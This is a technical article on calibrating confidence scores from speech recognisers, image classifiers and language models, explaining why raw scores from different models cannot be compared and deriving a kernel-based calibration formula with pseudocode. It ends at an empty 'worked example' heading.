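# Calibrating neural-network confidence scores so that outputs from different models can be compared

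## What a confidence score is and what it should mean

A confidence score is a number that a model attaches to an output, higher when the output is more likely to be correct. Speech recognisers, image classifiers and language models produce these scores, usually on a scale from 0 to 1, and other software acts on them. A transcript editor may underline words with low scores, and a phone may send a doubtful recording to a larger recogniser on a server. Few models come with a guarantee that nine in ten of the outputs scored 0.9 are correct, even though the score looks like a probability. Calibration adjusts scores until they match the observed frequency of correct outputs. Without it, outputs with the same score from two models may not be equally likely to be correct.

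Speech is a convenient example because a recogniser can score every word it outputs. *Multi-Task Learning for End-to-End ASR Word and Utterance Confidence...* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2021) includes an example from a recogniser at Google. A synthetic voice read out a five-word location in Philadelphia, beginning "upsal at". The recogniser dropped "upsal", replaced "at" with "absolut", got the next word wrong, and got the last two, "philadelphia" and "pa", right. The four words it produced had scores of 0.62, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.99. The lowest score was for a wrong word, but the other wrong word scored almost as high as the two correct ones, and none of the scores showed that "upsal" was missing.

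An image classifier is simpler than a language model because it gives each picture one class and one score. A language model's score usually applies to a whole answer, which may be hundreds of words long.

### Where the scores come from

Most scores start from the network's output probabilities. An image classifier computes a raw score $z_k$ for each class $k$, and the softmax function turns these into positive numbers that sum to 1:

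$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The network predicts the class with the largest $p_k$, and that value is the usual confidence score. It has the form of a probability, but it may not equal the probability that the prediction is correct. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) describes a network that detects vehicles in photographs, whose raw scores were too close to 0 and 1.

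A speech recogniser repeats the softmax step many times as it writes a transcript in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list of perhaps 5,000. The token scores then have to be combined into a score for each word. If a word consists of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, the mean is 0.75, the minimum 0.6 and the product 0.54. All three rules are in use. Jia and Van hamme (2026) took the mean in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, while Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025) found in *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation* that the minimum worked best for raw probabilities. Token scores from language models also have to be combined, over longer passages. Ten tokens at 0.95 each give a sequence probability of 0.60, but the common correction for length takes the tenth root, which brings the score back to 0.95.

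Jia and Van hamme also describe a bias caused by the search for the best transcript. The search keeps the token sequence with the best total score, so it sometimes keeps a token that ranked second at its step. Such a token cannot have a softmax probability above 0.5, since the token ranked above it has at least as much. Correct words containing these tokens therefore get scores that are too low, even in a recogniser whose scores are mostly too high.

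Entropy uses the whole output distribution instead of only its highest probability. The entropy $H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$ is zero when one option has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln V$, when all $V$ options are equally likely. One of the confidence scores that Laptev and Ginsburg (2022) define in *Fast Entropy-Based Methods of Word-Level Confidence Estimation...* is $1 - H/\ln V$. If the best of ten options has probability 0.6 and one other option has the remaining 0.4, this score is 0.71; if four other options have 0.1 each, it is 0.47, although the maximum probability is 0.6 in both cases. Evidence on which signal is better is mixed. Laptev and Ginsburg detected wrong words 1.5 to 4 times better with a tuned entropy score than with the maximum probability, but Oneață, Caranica and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation of Word-Level Confidence Estimation for End-to-End Automatic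 Speech Recognition*, got better results from plain log probabilities on most of their test sets before any further adjustment.

A third source is a separate network that learns to predict correctness. Weintraub, Beaufays and colleagues built one at SRI in 1997 and described it in *Neural-Network Based Measures of Confidence for Word Recognition*. Its inputs were thirteen measurements per recognised word, such as how well the sound fitted the word. They trained it on about 20,500 words from telephone conversations, with a target of 1 for a correct word and 0 for an incorrect one. This training pushes the output towards the probability that the word is correct. If a share $q$ of the words with given measurements are correct, the average squared error of a score $c$ is $q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2$, which is smallest at $c = q$. On new words, classifying each as correct or incorrect at a threshold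 of 0.5 was wrong 27.7% of the time, compared with 48.9% for a guess based only on the overall share of correct words.

Recent confidence estimators vary greatly in size. The one by Jia and Van hamme takes eight numbers per token as input and occupies less than 5 kilobytes. Yet on read English it cut the average gap between token score and accuracy from 1.75 to 0.30 percentage points. Aggarwal and colleagues retrained a copy of the speech recogniser Whisper to score Whisper's transcripts. The larger of their two models also separated right from wrong words in another company's transcripts better than that company's scores did.

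These newer networks end in the sigmoid function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. Its inverse is the logit, $\log(p/(1-p))$, the logarithm of the odds. Probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 have logits of −2.2, 0, 2.2 and 4.6, so the logit spreads out the region near 1, where confidence scores tend to cluster. Papers on classifiers also use "logits" for the raw class scores $z_k$. With two classes, softmax reduces to $\sigma(z_1 - z_2)$, so the difference in raw scores, $z_1 - z_2$, is the logit of $p_1$.

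A language model can also state its confidence in its text, for example as "80% sure", but these figures cluster at high values. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers to mathematics questions from three open models. Fewer than 5% of stated confidences were below 0.5, and wrong answers were bunched at the same few high values as right ones. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), forecasts with a stated probability of 0.93 were correct 70% of the time. It is still unclear whether token probabilities are better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites earlier comparisons that went both ways, and shows that the signal that looks better can change with the method of measurement even when the answers stay the same.

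### What counts as correct

Checking or adjusting a score also requires knowing whether the output was correct. For speech, a person writes down what the speaker said, and a program aligns the recognised words with this reference using the fewest possible substitutions, insertions and deletions. Recognised words that match their partners count as correct; substituted and inserted words count as incorrect. The alignment is partly a convention. In the Philadelphia sentence, it pairs "absolut" with "at" and treats "upsal" as deleted, though pairing "absolut" with "upsal" and deleting "at" would take the same number of edits. Weintraub and colleagues also considered timing, counting a recognised word as correct only if it was identical to the spoken word and more than half of each overlapped with the other. Changing the rule changes which words count as correct, and therefore the probability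 that a calibrated score estimates.

The unit being scored matters as much as the rule for judging it correct. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Word-Level Confidence For Subword End-to-End ASR*, give the example of a recogniser that correctly outputs "morning" as "mor" plus "ning" while the reference splits it into "morn" plus "ing". Both tokens count as wrong, although the word is right. If the recogniser instead outputs "go" for "good", which the reference splits into "go" plus "od", the token is right but the word is wrong. A score of 0.9 therefore refers to a different event depending on whether it is for a token, a word or a whole sentence, which is correct only if every word is. Anyone comparing two models has to choose one unit for both before fitting anything.

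Word-level scores can't flag missing words, because the recogniser has produced nothing to score. Researchers usually drop these errors, called deletions, from the data. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, aligned the output of nine current recognisers and set aside 7,489 deletions out of 394,348 word pairs, about 2%. The share can be far larger when the recordings differ from the training material. Ragni, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence Estimation and Deletion Prediction Using Bidirectional Recurrent Neural Networks*, ran a telephone-speech recogniser on news broadcasts, and deletions rose from 8.3% to 19.0% while substitutions barely changed. When they selected telephone transcripts by average confidence, deletions began to rise again above an average of about 0.8, so the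 most confident transcripts may have the most words missing. A sentence-level label does account for deletions, because one missing word makes the sentence incorrect.

An image classifier's answer counts as correct if it matches the known class. A language model's answer may be counted as correct if it exactly matches a reference answer or passes a software test. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) regards open-ended text as the unsolved case, because many different answers are valid and neither "correct" nor "the probability of the answer" has an agreed definition.

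### Confidence as the probability of being correct

*A Probabilistic Approach to Confidence Estimation and Evaluation* (Gillick, Ito and Young, 1997) proposed that the confidence of a recognised word should be the probability that the word is correct. The paper starts from the base rate $p$, the long-run share of recognised words that are correct. Without other information, $p$ is the right confidence for every word. It differs from one minus the word error rate, which divides all errors, including deletions, by the number of words spoken. In the Philadelphia sentence, two of the four recognised words are correct, so the share is 50%. There are three errors and five spoken words, so the word error rate is 60%, and one minus that is 40%.

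To improve on the base rate they set the logit of each word's confidence equal to a weighted sum of five measurements plus a constant. The most informative measurement was generally the share of the recogniser's hundred best transcripts that had the word in the same place. They chose the weights to maximise the average log-likelihood

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[c_i \log p_i + (1-c_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$

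where $p_i$ is the confidence of word $i$ and $c_i$ is 1 if the word is correct and 0 if not. The formula treats errors as independent of one another, which they conceded was somewhat unrealistic. They reported $e^L$, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model had assigned to what actually happened. On new telephone conversations in English it rose from 0.526 with the base rate alone to 0.585 with the fitted confidences, and on newspaper text read aloud from 0.688 to 0.766.

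Those figures depend on the recogniser's error rate as well as its confidence scores. The newspaper recordings start at 0.688 because 88% of the recognised words were correct, which makes correctness easy to predict. Spanish telephone calls, with 44% correct, start at 0.504. A recogniser with few errors gets a high figure before its confidence scores contribute anything, so the measure cannot show which of two recognisers has the better confidence scores. Gillick and colleagues left comparing systems with different error rates to later work. Normalised cross entropy partly solves this problem by expressing the gain over the base rate as a share of the uncertainty that remains when only the base rate is known.

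### Calibration and discrimination

Scores are calibrated if, among the outputs with score $s$, a share $s$ are correct, for every value of $s$ that occurs. Discrimination is how well the scores separate correct from incorrect outputs, whatever their numerical scale. A model can have either property without the other. Suppose two models each produce ten outputs, seven of them correct, with these scores:

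| | Seven correct outputs | Three incorrect outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 each | 0.70 each |
| Model B | 0.99 each | 0.90 each |

Model A is calibrated, since 70% of the outputs it scored 0.70 are correct, but its scores are useless for finding the three errors. Model B scores every correct output above every incorrect one, so a threshold of 0.95 separates them perfectly. But Model B is badly calibrated, because none of the outputs it scored 0.90 is correct, when 90% should be. Mapping 0.99 to 1 and 0.90 to 0 fixes this. No function of the score can make Model A's scores separate errors from correct outputs, because it would give all ten outputs the same value. Ten outputs are far too few to establish calibration in practice, so the table stands for a pattern in a large sample.

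Measurements on language models show shortfalls both in calibration and in separating correct answers from incorrect ones. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence and 0.03 to 0.11 for calibrated token probabilities. Calibrating the stated confidence could narrow that difference. The probability that a random correct answer scored higher than a random incorrect one was 0.53 to 0.60 for stated confidence and 0.63 to 0.75 for token probabilities, where 0.5 is chance. Rescaling that keeps the order of the scores does not change these figures. Higher accuracy does not guarantee calibration either. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that the average confidence of LeNet, an early image network, closely matched its accuracy, while the more accurate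 ResNet had an average confidence well above its accuracy.

### Score densities, thresholds and two kinds of error

Plotting the score's probability density separately for correct and incorrect outputs gives a fuller picture of discrimination. Weintraub and colleagues plotted these two score densities for their best measurements and saw two distinct humps with a large overlap, in which scores are ambiguous.

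Many applications need a yes or no, so they accept outputs that score above a threshold and reject the rest. *On Modeling ASR Word Confidence* (Jeon, Jordan and Krishnamoorthy, 2019) uses the standard terms for the two resulting errors. A miss is a correct output that is rejected, and the miss rate is the share of correct outputs that are missed. A false alarm is an incorrect output that is accepted, and the false alarm rate is the share of incorrect outputs that cause false alarms. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. The equal error rate is the value of the two rates at the threshold where they are equal.

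Neither rate depends on the base rate, but the share of rejected words that are wrong does. Suppose a threshold has a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 30% on 1,000 words. If 900 of the words are correct, it rejects 90 correct words and 70 incorrect ones, so fewer than half of the rejected words are wrong. If only 500 are correct, it rejects 50 correct words and 350 incorrect ones, so seven in eight are wrong. Accurate recognisers are like the first case. Kuhn and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for each transcript and found that only 41% to 55% of the words flagged as errors were errors, depending on the recogniser.

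## Why raw scores from separately trained models cannot be compared

A score can rank one model's outputs well and still be a poor guide to choosing between that model and another. Take a new pair of models, A and B, that answer the same questions and give only two scores each:

| | Half of the outputs | Other half | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | score 0.95, 98% correct | score 0.60, 80% correct | 89% |
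| Model B | score 0.99, 85% correct | score 0.90, 65% correct | 75% |

In both models the higher score goes with the more accurate outputs. But A's scores are too low and B's are too high. Highest-confidence selection runs both models on each question and keeps the output with the higher score. Assume that A's score on a question is independent of B's, and that each model's accuracy depends only on its own score. The four possible pairs of scores are then equally common:

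| Score of A | Score of B | Kept on raw scores | Kept on calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.99 | B, 85% correct | A, 98% correct |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | A, 98% correct | A, 98% correct |
| 0.60 | 0.99 | B, 85% correct | B, 85% correct |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | B, 65% correct | A, 80% correct |
| Average | | 83.3% correct | 90.3% correct |

Choosing the model with the higher raw score selects B in three of the four pairs, and accuracy is almost six percentage points lower than using A alone. Calibration replaces A's scores with 0.98 and 0.80, and B's with 0.85 and 0.65. Choosing by calibrated score is then 1.3 points more accurate than using A alone. The whole gain comes from the third pair, where B is more likely to be correct.

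The same loss occurs in real systems. Jeon and colleagues combined speech recognisers by raw confidence, and in 392 of 502 combinations the result had more word errors than the best single recogniser. *Who Should Lead Decoding Now?* (2026) describes a similar test with two language models, LLaDA and Dream, which fill in the blank positions of a text in any order instead of writing from left to right. The models worked in parallel, and at regular intervals both continued from the partial answer with the higher confidence. When each model rated only its own partial answer, the pair solved 42.4% of the problems in the mathematics test MATH500, compared with 48.0% for Dream alone and 37.4% for LLaDA alone. When both models rated both partial answers and the average decided, the pair solved 47.0%. On GSM8K, an easier mathematics test, choosing the wrong model did less harm because the two were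 about equally accurate, at 78.8% for LLaDA and 78.4% for Dream, and the pair reached 81.4% even with self-ratings.

### Thresholds and averages

A threshold can fail in the same way when one model replaces another. Suppose an application accepts every output scored 0.90 or more, and its developers replace Model A with Model B. With Model A, it accepted half of the outputs, and 2% of those were wrong; with Model B, it accepts all of them, and 25% are wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.95 only lowers the error rate among accepted outputs to 15%. Jeon and colleagues raise this problem for a personal assistant, where the software that interprets requests uses the recogniser's confidence scores and has to keep working after each recogniser update.

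Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration*, proved a bound on the damage. Let $\tau$ be the threshold, $q$ the share of outputs that score at least $\tau$, and $\epsilon$ the average absolute gap between a score and the accuracy at that score. Then

$$\text{accuracy of accepted outputs} \;\ge\; \tau - \frac{\epsilon}{q}$$

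For Model B, the gaps are 0.14 and 0.25, so $\epsilon$ is 0.195. A threshold of 0.90 accepts every output, and the bound guarantees an accuracy of only 0.705, while the actual accuracy is 0.75. For a calibrated model, $\epsilon$ is zero, so the guaranteed accuracy equals the threshold. If $\epsilon$ is unknown, there is no guarantee, because a model could give every output a score of 1 and nearly always be wrong.

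Averaging raw scores can give the most overconfident model too much influence. Suppose three models decide whether a picture shows a cat or a dog. Two choose "cat" with a probability of 0.60 each, and the third chooses "dog" with 0.99. The average probability of "cat" is (0.60 + 0.60 + 0.01)/3 = 0.40, so "dog" wins. But if the first two models are right 80% of the time when they report 0.60, and the third is right 85% of the time when it reports 0.99, the calibrated probabilities of "cat" are 0.80, 0.80 and 0.15. Their average is 0.58, so "cat" wins.

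Multiplying probabilities makes the problem worse, because a single value near zero pulls the whole product close to zero. In the same example, the raw products favour "dog" by 44 to 1. Speech recognisers often multiply probabilities from several networks, or equivalently add their logarithms, while searching for the best transcript. Lee and Chang (2021), in *Deep neural network calibration for E2E speech recognition system*, identified overconfidence as a problem at this step and found that calibrating the networks could improve the search.

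### Training that pushes scores towards 0 and 1

Developers train most classifiers, speech recognisers and language models with the cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. If there are two options and the correct one leads by 2 in raw score, $p$ is 0.88 and the loss is 0.127. Doubling the raw scores raises $p$ to 0.98 and lowers the loss to 0.018. Doubling them again raises $p$ to 0.9997 and lowers the loss to 0.0003. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss on an example the network already gets right by making the scores more extreme, even though the prediction stays the same.

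In principle, minimising this loss should still produce calibrated scores, as minimising squared error does. But training uses only the training examples, and a large network may get almost all of those right. Scores near 1 match its accuracy on those examples but are too high on new inputs, where it makes more mistakes.

The resulting scores can be very close to 1. *ADS-C* (2026) reports the median top probability of three image classifiers: above 0.99999 on CIFAR-10 (ten classes), 0.994 on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) and 0.9996 on Tiny-ImageNet (two hundred classes). A threshold of 0.99 may reject a large share of one classifier's outputs and very few of another's.

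Memorised training data is the usual explanation for overconfidence, but *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites several others. Some simple classifiers, including logistic regression, are overconfident even with few parameters and plenty of data. The rectified linear unit, a common building block of neural networks, causes overconfidence on inputs far from the training data. The review also cites evidence that a network's design affects calibration more than its size does, and that recent image models, especially those without convolutions, are among the best calibrated. Because the degree of overconfidence can differ between networks, the errors cannot be assumed to cancel when two networks are compared.

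After a language model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further by rewarding answers that people prefer. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), this stage systematically worsens calibration. The same model can therefore need different calibration maps before and after this training.

### Different training objectives

Changing only the loss function can change the scale of the scores by an order of magnitude. Cacioli (2026), in *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing*, trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy and then with squared error, ten times each, keeping the other settings the same. The outcomes were nearly identical except in scale:

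| | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.5% | 79.0% |
| Probability that a correct output scores above an incorrect one | 0.842 | 0.836 |
| Average length of the vector of raw class scores | 11.5 | 0.78 |
| Average lead in raw score | 2.69 | 0.49 |

After the softmax, a lead of 2.69 makes the top class about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, while a lead of 0.49 makes it 1.6 times as probable. Choosing the more confident of these networks would nearly always mean choosing the one trained with cross-entropy, though it is no more accurate. The experiment used one small architecture and one set of pictures, so the factor of 15 may not hold elsewhere.

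Contrastive image-text models differ even more from ordinary classifiers. CLIP, the best known, turns a picture and a text into two vectors. Its training on captioned pictures raises the cosine similarity of matching pairs and lowers that of mismatched ones. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a short text for each class. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the softmax directly to these similarities and got nearly uniform probabilities, with the top class only slightly above the rest even when CLIP was right. Supervised classifiers, trained with cross-entropy on labelled pictures from the task itself, tend to give sharply peaked probabilities.

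Simple arithmetic explains most of the flatness. If the similarity is 0.30 for the right class and 0.20 for each of nine others, the softmax gives the right class 0.109, barely more than the 0.1 of a random guess. Multiplying the similarities by 100 first raises this to 0.9996. CLIP's own training includes such a multiplier, so part of the contrast comes from leaving it out. The same model and picture can therefore yield a score of 0.11 or 0.9996, depending on a constant unrelated to how often the model is right.

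Li and colleagues wanted to blend CLIP's probabilities with those of a supervised classifier, weighting each model by its confidence. If the classifier's top probability is 0.95 and CLIP's is 0.11, the classifier gets 90% of the weight, regardless of which model is more accurate.

### Different data and base rates

Two models can distribute scores over their correct and incorrect outputs in the same way, yet an output with a given score can be more likely to be correct in one model than in the other. Suppose two recognisers each give a score of 0.9 to 30% of their correct words and 10% of their incorrect ones. The first gets 900 words out of 1,000 right, so 270 correct and 10 incorrect words score 0.9, and 96% of the words with that score are correct. The second gets 600 out of 1,000 right, so 180 correct and 40 incorrect words score 0.9, and only 82% of the words with that score are correct.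 The difference is due entirely to the base rate, the proportion of words each recogniser gets right, which can also change after a model is deployed.

Scores also depend on the training data. Li and colleagues note that a supervised classifier typically becomes overconfident on pictures that differ from those it was trained on. If two models were trained on different collections, a new picture may resemble one model's training data but not the other's, and the second model's score may not drop enough to reflect this. Zhang and colleagues point out that even for a single model, the same score can correspond to quite different accuracies on different datasets.

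### Different numbers of alternatives

With $K$ options, the highest softmax probability cannot be below $1/K$. A model's top probability is therefore at least 0.25 on a question with four options, but can be as low as 0.001 for a classifier with a thousand classes. The number of options also affects the probability that a given lead in raw score produces. If one option leads each of the others by 4, it gets a probability of 0.86 among ten options and 0.22 among two hundred.

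Training can compensate by producing larger leads. In *ADS-C*, the classifier with two hundred classes had a higher median score than the one with a hundred. *ADS-C* concludes that overconfidence depends on the model's quality, not on the number of classes. Three classifiers that also differ in design and training data are weak evidence for such a general claim, but they show that more classes need not mean lower scores.

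Correcting for the number of options can introduce a new mismatch between models' scores. With the entropy score $1 - H/\ln V$, where $H$ is the entropy of the output probabilities and $V$ is the number of options, a model that gives two options probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0.71 if there are ten options in all, but 0.92 if there are 5,000. Two recognisers with token lists of different sizes would therefore get different scores for the same split between two tokens.

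### Sums and averages over different lengths

Without a correction for length, a model that writes short outputs tends to score higher than one that writes long outputs. But the usual correction, taking the nth root of the probability of a sequence of n tokens, makes the score depend on how the model splits text into tokens. If two models both give a sentence a total probability of 0.60, and one splits it into ten tokens and the other into fifteen, the first scores 0.950 and the second scores 0.967, so the second looks more confident.

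The same difficulty affects any signal that is summed over positions. Besides confidence, *Who Should Lead Decoding Now?* tested a count of how often the most probable token changed while a model was working out its answer, treating fewer changes as a good sign. When a model has more positions still to fill, there are more chances for the most probable token to change. Dividing the count by the number of positions raised accuracy modestly, from 82.6% to 83.5% on GSM8K and from 47.8% to 48.6% on MATH500.

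### Rescaling without calibration

Much of the problem is a matter of scale, so standardising the scores helps, but in the example it still gives worse results than using Model A alone. Standardising means subtracting each model's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation, which requires no labelled outputs. Model A has a mean of 0.775 and a standard deviation of 0.175, and Model B has a mean of 0.945 and a standard deviation of 0.045, so each model's two scores become +1 and −1. The models then tie on half of the questions. If a coin toss decides the ties, selection is right 86.8% of the time, compared with 83.3% using raw scores and 89% using Model A alone.

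Standardising removed the difference in scale, but it also removed the information that A is right 14 percentage points more often than B. Standardising also always ranks B's higher score above A's lower one. That ranking is correct here, because B's higher score is right 85% of the time and A's lower score is right 80% of the time, but it would be the same if B's higher score were right only 70% of the time.

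Standardising makes more sense when there are no labels to calibrate with. In *Routing with Generated Data*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked without labels on pools of six language models. They standardised each model's log-probabilities, then scored each answer by adding up the standardised values of the models that gave it. A model that is less confident than usual has a negative value, so agreement can lower an answer's score. For example, two models that agree at −0.5 each total −1.0 and lose to a single dissenter at −0.8. Niu and colleagues report that in practice the method behaves much like a majority vote, which suggests that the confidence values seldom decide the outcome.

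Zhang and colleagues also standardise the models' raw class scores to a common scale, but only after calibrating. They then weight each model by its calibrated confidence, and these weights restore information about accuracy.

Another label-free approach adjusts one model's scores to resemble another's. Li and colleagues divided CLIP's similarities by a constant, chosen to bring its probabilities as close as possible to those of the supervised classifier. They used the blend of the two models to estimate the classifier's error rate on unlabelled pictures. Their estimates were off by 6.53 percentage points on average, against 6.72 for the best rival method. When they replaced CLIP with SigLIP, a similar image-text model, the average error was 7.32 points, worse than the rival's. The adjustment makes the two models compatible but doesn't calibrate either one, so if the classifier is overconfident,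 CLIP's adjusted scores will tend to be overconfident too.

Matching the scales of different models' scores can even make confidence worse at separating correct outputs from incorrect ones. Cacioli divided the raw class scores of the networks trained with cross-entropy by about 15 to match the scale of those from networks trained with squared error. When confidence was measured as the gap between the two highest probabilities, the chance that a correct output scored above an incorrect one fell from 0.841 to 0.789. Dividing all the class scores by one number never changes which class comes first, but it can change which pictures have the highest confidence, because each probability depends on the scores of all ten classes.

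### When raw scores are enough

Selecting the output with the highest confidence can work without calibrated scores. If the same increasing function maps both models' raw scores to probabilities of being correct, the output with the higher raw score is also more likely to be correct. Averaging the scores can still go wrong, because an average depends on their size as well as their order.

Comparing raw scores has long worked in one-vs-all classification. This method trains a separate classifier to distinguish each class from all the others, and picks the class whose classifier gives the largest output. The classifiers are often support vector machines (SVMs), whose outputs are not probabilities. Contrary to much of the published work of the time, Rifkin and Klautau (2004) argued in *In Defense of One-Vs-All Classification* that this method is as accurate as any other if the individual classifiers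 are well tuned.

Their results are more mixed than that thesis suggests. Rifkin (2006), in *Multiclass Classification*, compared one-vs-all with a scheme that trains a classifier for every pair of classes. Across ten datasets, one-vs-all was clearly better on two and clearly worse on three, with no clear difference on the other five. At worst, its error rate was 53.7%, against 42.8% for the pairwise scheme. Raw scores may not explain these losses, since the pairwise scheme also adds up raw outputs. The datasets were also a hard test, chosen mostly because an earlier study had found a difference between the two schemes on them.

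Tuning matters a great deal for one-vs-all classification. On one satellite-image dataset, other researchers had reported an error rate of 40.9% for one-vs-all. Rifkin got 7.8% with a different type of SVM, using cross-validation to choose one set of parameters for all classes.

Schmieder and Yang (2013), in *Maximum Discriminant Margin Transform of Discriminant Functions*, tested when raw outputs need rescaling. They multiplied each class's output by one constant and added another, choosing both constants on labelled examples so that the correct class would come out on top. For one-vs-all SVMs this changed nothing on any of four datasets. They then tried one-class SVMs, each of which learns from the examples of a single class and never sees the others. Here the rescaling cut the error rate everywhere:

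| Dataset | Raw outputs | Rescaled outputs |
|---|---|---|
| dna | 30.69% | 7.08% |
| letter | 5.48% | 3.50% |
| satimage | 13.35% | 8.95% |
| usps | 9.12% | 4.90% |

Schmieder and Yang attribute the difference to two things that one-vs-all SVMs share and one-class SVMs do not. One-vs-all SVMs all learn from the same full set of examples, and the method fixes each one's output at +1 or −1 for certain examples near the boundary, which gives them a common unit. That unit can become unreliable, though. When they chose a setting that made the one-vs-all SVMs overfit, rescaling improved those as well.

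Neural networks from different developers or different years usually have less in common than a set of one-vs-all SVMs. For example, each of the nine recognisers that Jeon and colleagues combined had its own vocabulary, acoustic model and language model. Checking whether two such models' scores are on the same scale requires outputs from both, labelled correct or incorrect. Fitting a calibration map for each model requires the same data.

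## Computing a probability from the score densities of correct and incorrect outputs

A calibration set is a collection of outputs labelled correct or incorrect. It shows how often each score occurs among the correct outputs and among the incorrect ones. Bayes' rule combines these two frequencies with the base rate of correct outputs to give the probability that an output with that score is correct. Jeon and colleagues at Apple used this approach to make the scores of different speech recognisers comparable. Their method reduces to a short formula with one setting, the steepness $L$.

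### From Bayes' rule to a formula

Let $y$ be a raw score, $c$ the event that the output is correct and $w$ the event that it is wrong. The score densities are $p(y \mid c)$ among correct outputs and $p(y \mid w)$ among incorrect ones, and $P(c)$ is the base rate. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(c \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid c)\,P(c)}{p(y \mid c)\,P(c) + p(y \mid w)\,P(w)}$$

The same rule is simpler in odds. The odds of being correct at score $y$ are the base odds, $P(c)/P(w)$, times the likelihood ratio, $p(y \mid c)/p(y \mid w)$. For example, the two recognisers that each gave a score of 0.9 to 30% of their correct words and 10% of their incorrect ones both have a likelihood ratio of 3 at that score. Their base odds of 9 and 1.5 become odds of 27 and 4.5, or probabilities of 96% and 82%.

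If the calibration set has $N_c$ correct and $N_w$ incorrect outputs, the base rate $P(c)$ is about $N_c/(N_c+N_w)$. The densities are harder to estimate, because scores are usually continuous and a new score may not exactly match any score in the calibration set.

Jeon and colleagues therefore start from the cumulative distribution, the share of correct outputs that score $y$ or less. If $y$ is a threshold, these are the correct outputs that it rejects, so the cumulative distribution is the miss rate $P_M(y)$. A density is the slope of a cumulative distribution. For incorrect outputs, the false alarm rate $P_{FA}(y)$ is the share that score above the threshold, which is one minus the cumulative distribution, so the slope changes sign:

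$$p(y \mid c) = \frac{d}{dy}P_M(y), \qquad p(y \mid w) = -\frac{d}{dy}P_{FA}(y)$$

Where many correct outputs have similar scores, a small rise in the threshold rejects many of them and the miss rate climbs steeply.

The miss rate also comes from counting:

$$P_M(y) \approx \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i\ \text{correct}} u(y - y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the score of the $i$th output, and the step function $u(x)$ is 1 when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. This estimate is a staircase. Its slope is zero on every step and infinite at every jump, so it gives no usable density. Jeon and colleagues replace the step with a sigmoid, $u(x) \approx 1/(1+e^{-Lx})$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The larger the steepness $L$, the closer the sigmoid is to a step. Its derivative is a smooth bump:

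$$b(x) = \frac{L\,e^{-Lx}}{(1+e^{-Lx})^2}$$

The bump is symmetric, with an area of 1 and a height of $L/4$, and it falls to half its height at a distance of $1.76/L$ from the centre. Differentiating the smoothed miss rate puts one bump on the score of each correct output and averages them. The false alarm rate does the same for the incorrect outputs:

$$p(y \mid c) \approx \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i\ \text{correct}} b(y-y_i), \qquad p(y \mid w) \approx \frac{1}{N_w}\sum_{j\ \text{incorrect}} b(y-y_j)$$

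Putting these into Bayes' rule gives the closed formula. If the base rate comes from the same counts, $N_c$ and $N_w$ cancel:

$$P(c \mid y) \approx \frac{\sum_{i\ \text{correct}} b(y-y_i)}{\sum_{i\ \text{all}} b(y-y_i)}$$

The calibrated score is thus the weighted fraction of labelled outputs that are correct, where each output's weight shrinks as its score gets further from $y$.

Statisticians have used this fraction since 1964 under the name Nadaraya–Watson kernel regression, where the kernel is the bump. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) uses it to plot accuracy against score. *Estimating Classification Confidence Using Kernel Densities* (Salamon, Salamon and colleagues, 2022) uses it as a calibration map, as Jeon and colleagues do, but with Gaussian bumps.

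### Pseudocode

The factor $L$ in front of the bump also cancels in the fraction, so the program can leave it out. Because the bump is symmetric, the program can use the absolute value of the distance, which keeps the exponential from overflowing.

```
function bump(x):
    t = exp(-abs(x))
    return t / (1 + t)^2

function calibrate(y, correct_scores, incorrect_scores, L):
    c = sum of bump(L * (y - s)) for s in correct_scores
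    w = sum of bump(L * (y - s)) for s in incorrect_scores
    return c / (c + w)
```

The short form is right only if the base rate in the calibration set matches the base rate where the model is used. Salamon and colleagues had this problem with PhANNs, a classifier that sorts proteins of bacterial viruses into eleven classes. For one class, they found about 3,000 more examples and added them to the 1,227 already in the test set. All the new examples belonged to the class, so the incorrect outputs stayed the same and the calibrated confidence could only rise, even though the classifier had not changed. If the base rate in use is known to be different, dividing `c` and `w` by their own counts and multiplying them by the new $P(c)$ and $P(w)$ corrects for the difference.

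The sums should include only outputs that the model produced. A classifier also scores every class it did not choose, and Salamon and colleagues found that counting those scores made the confidence too low. They also fit a separate map for each predicted class, because the classes differ so much in reliability. For example, PhANNs is right only 7% of the time when it predicts "minor capsid".

### A worked example

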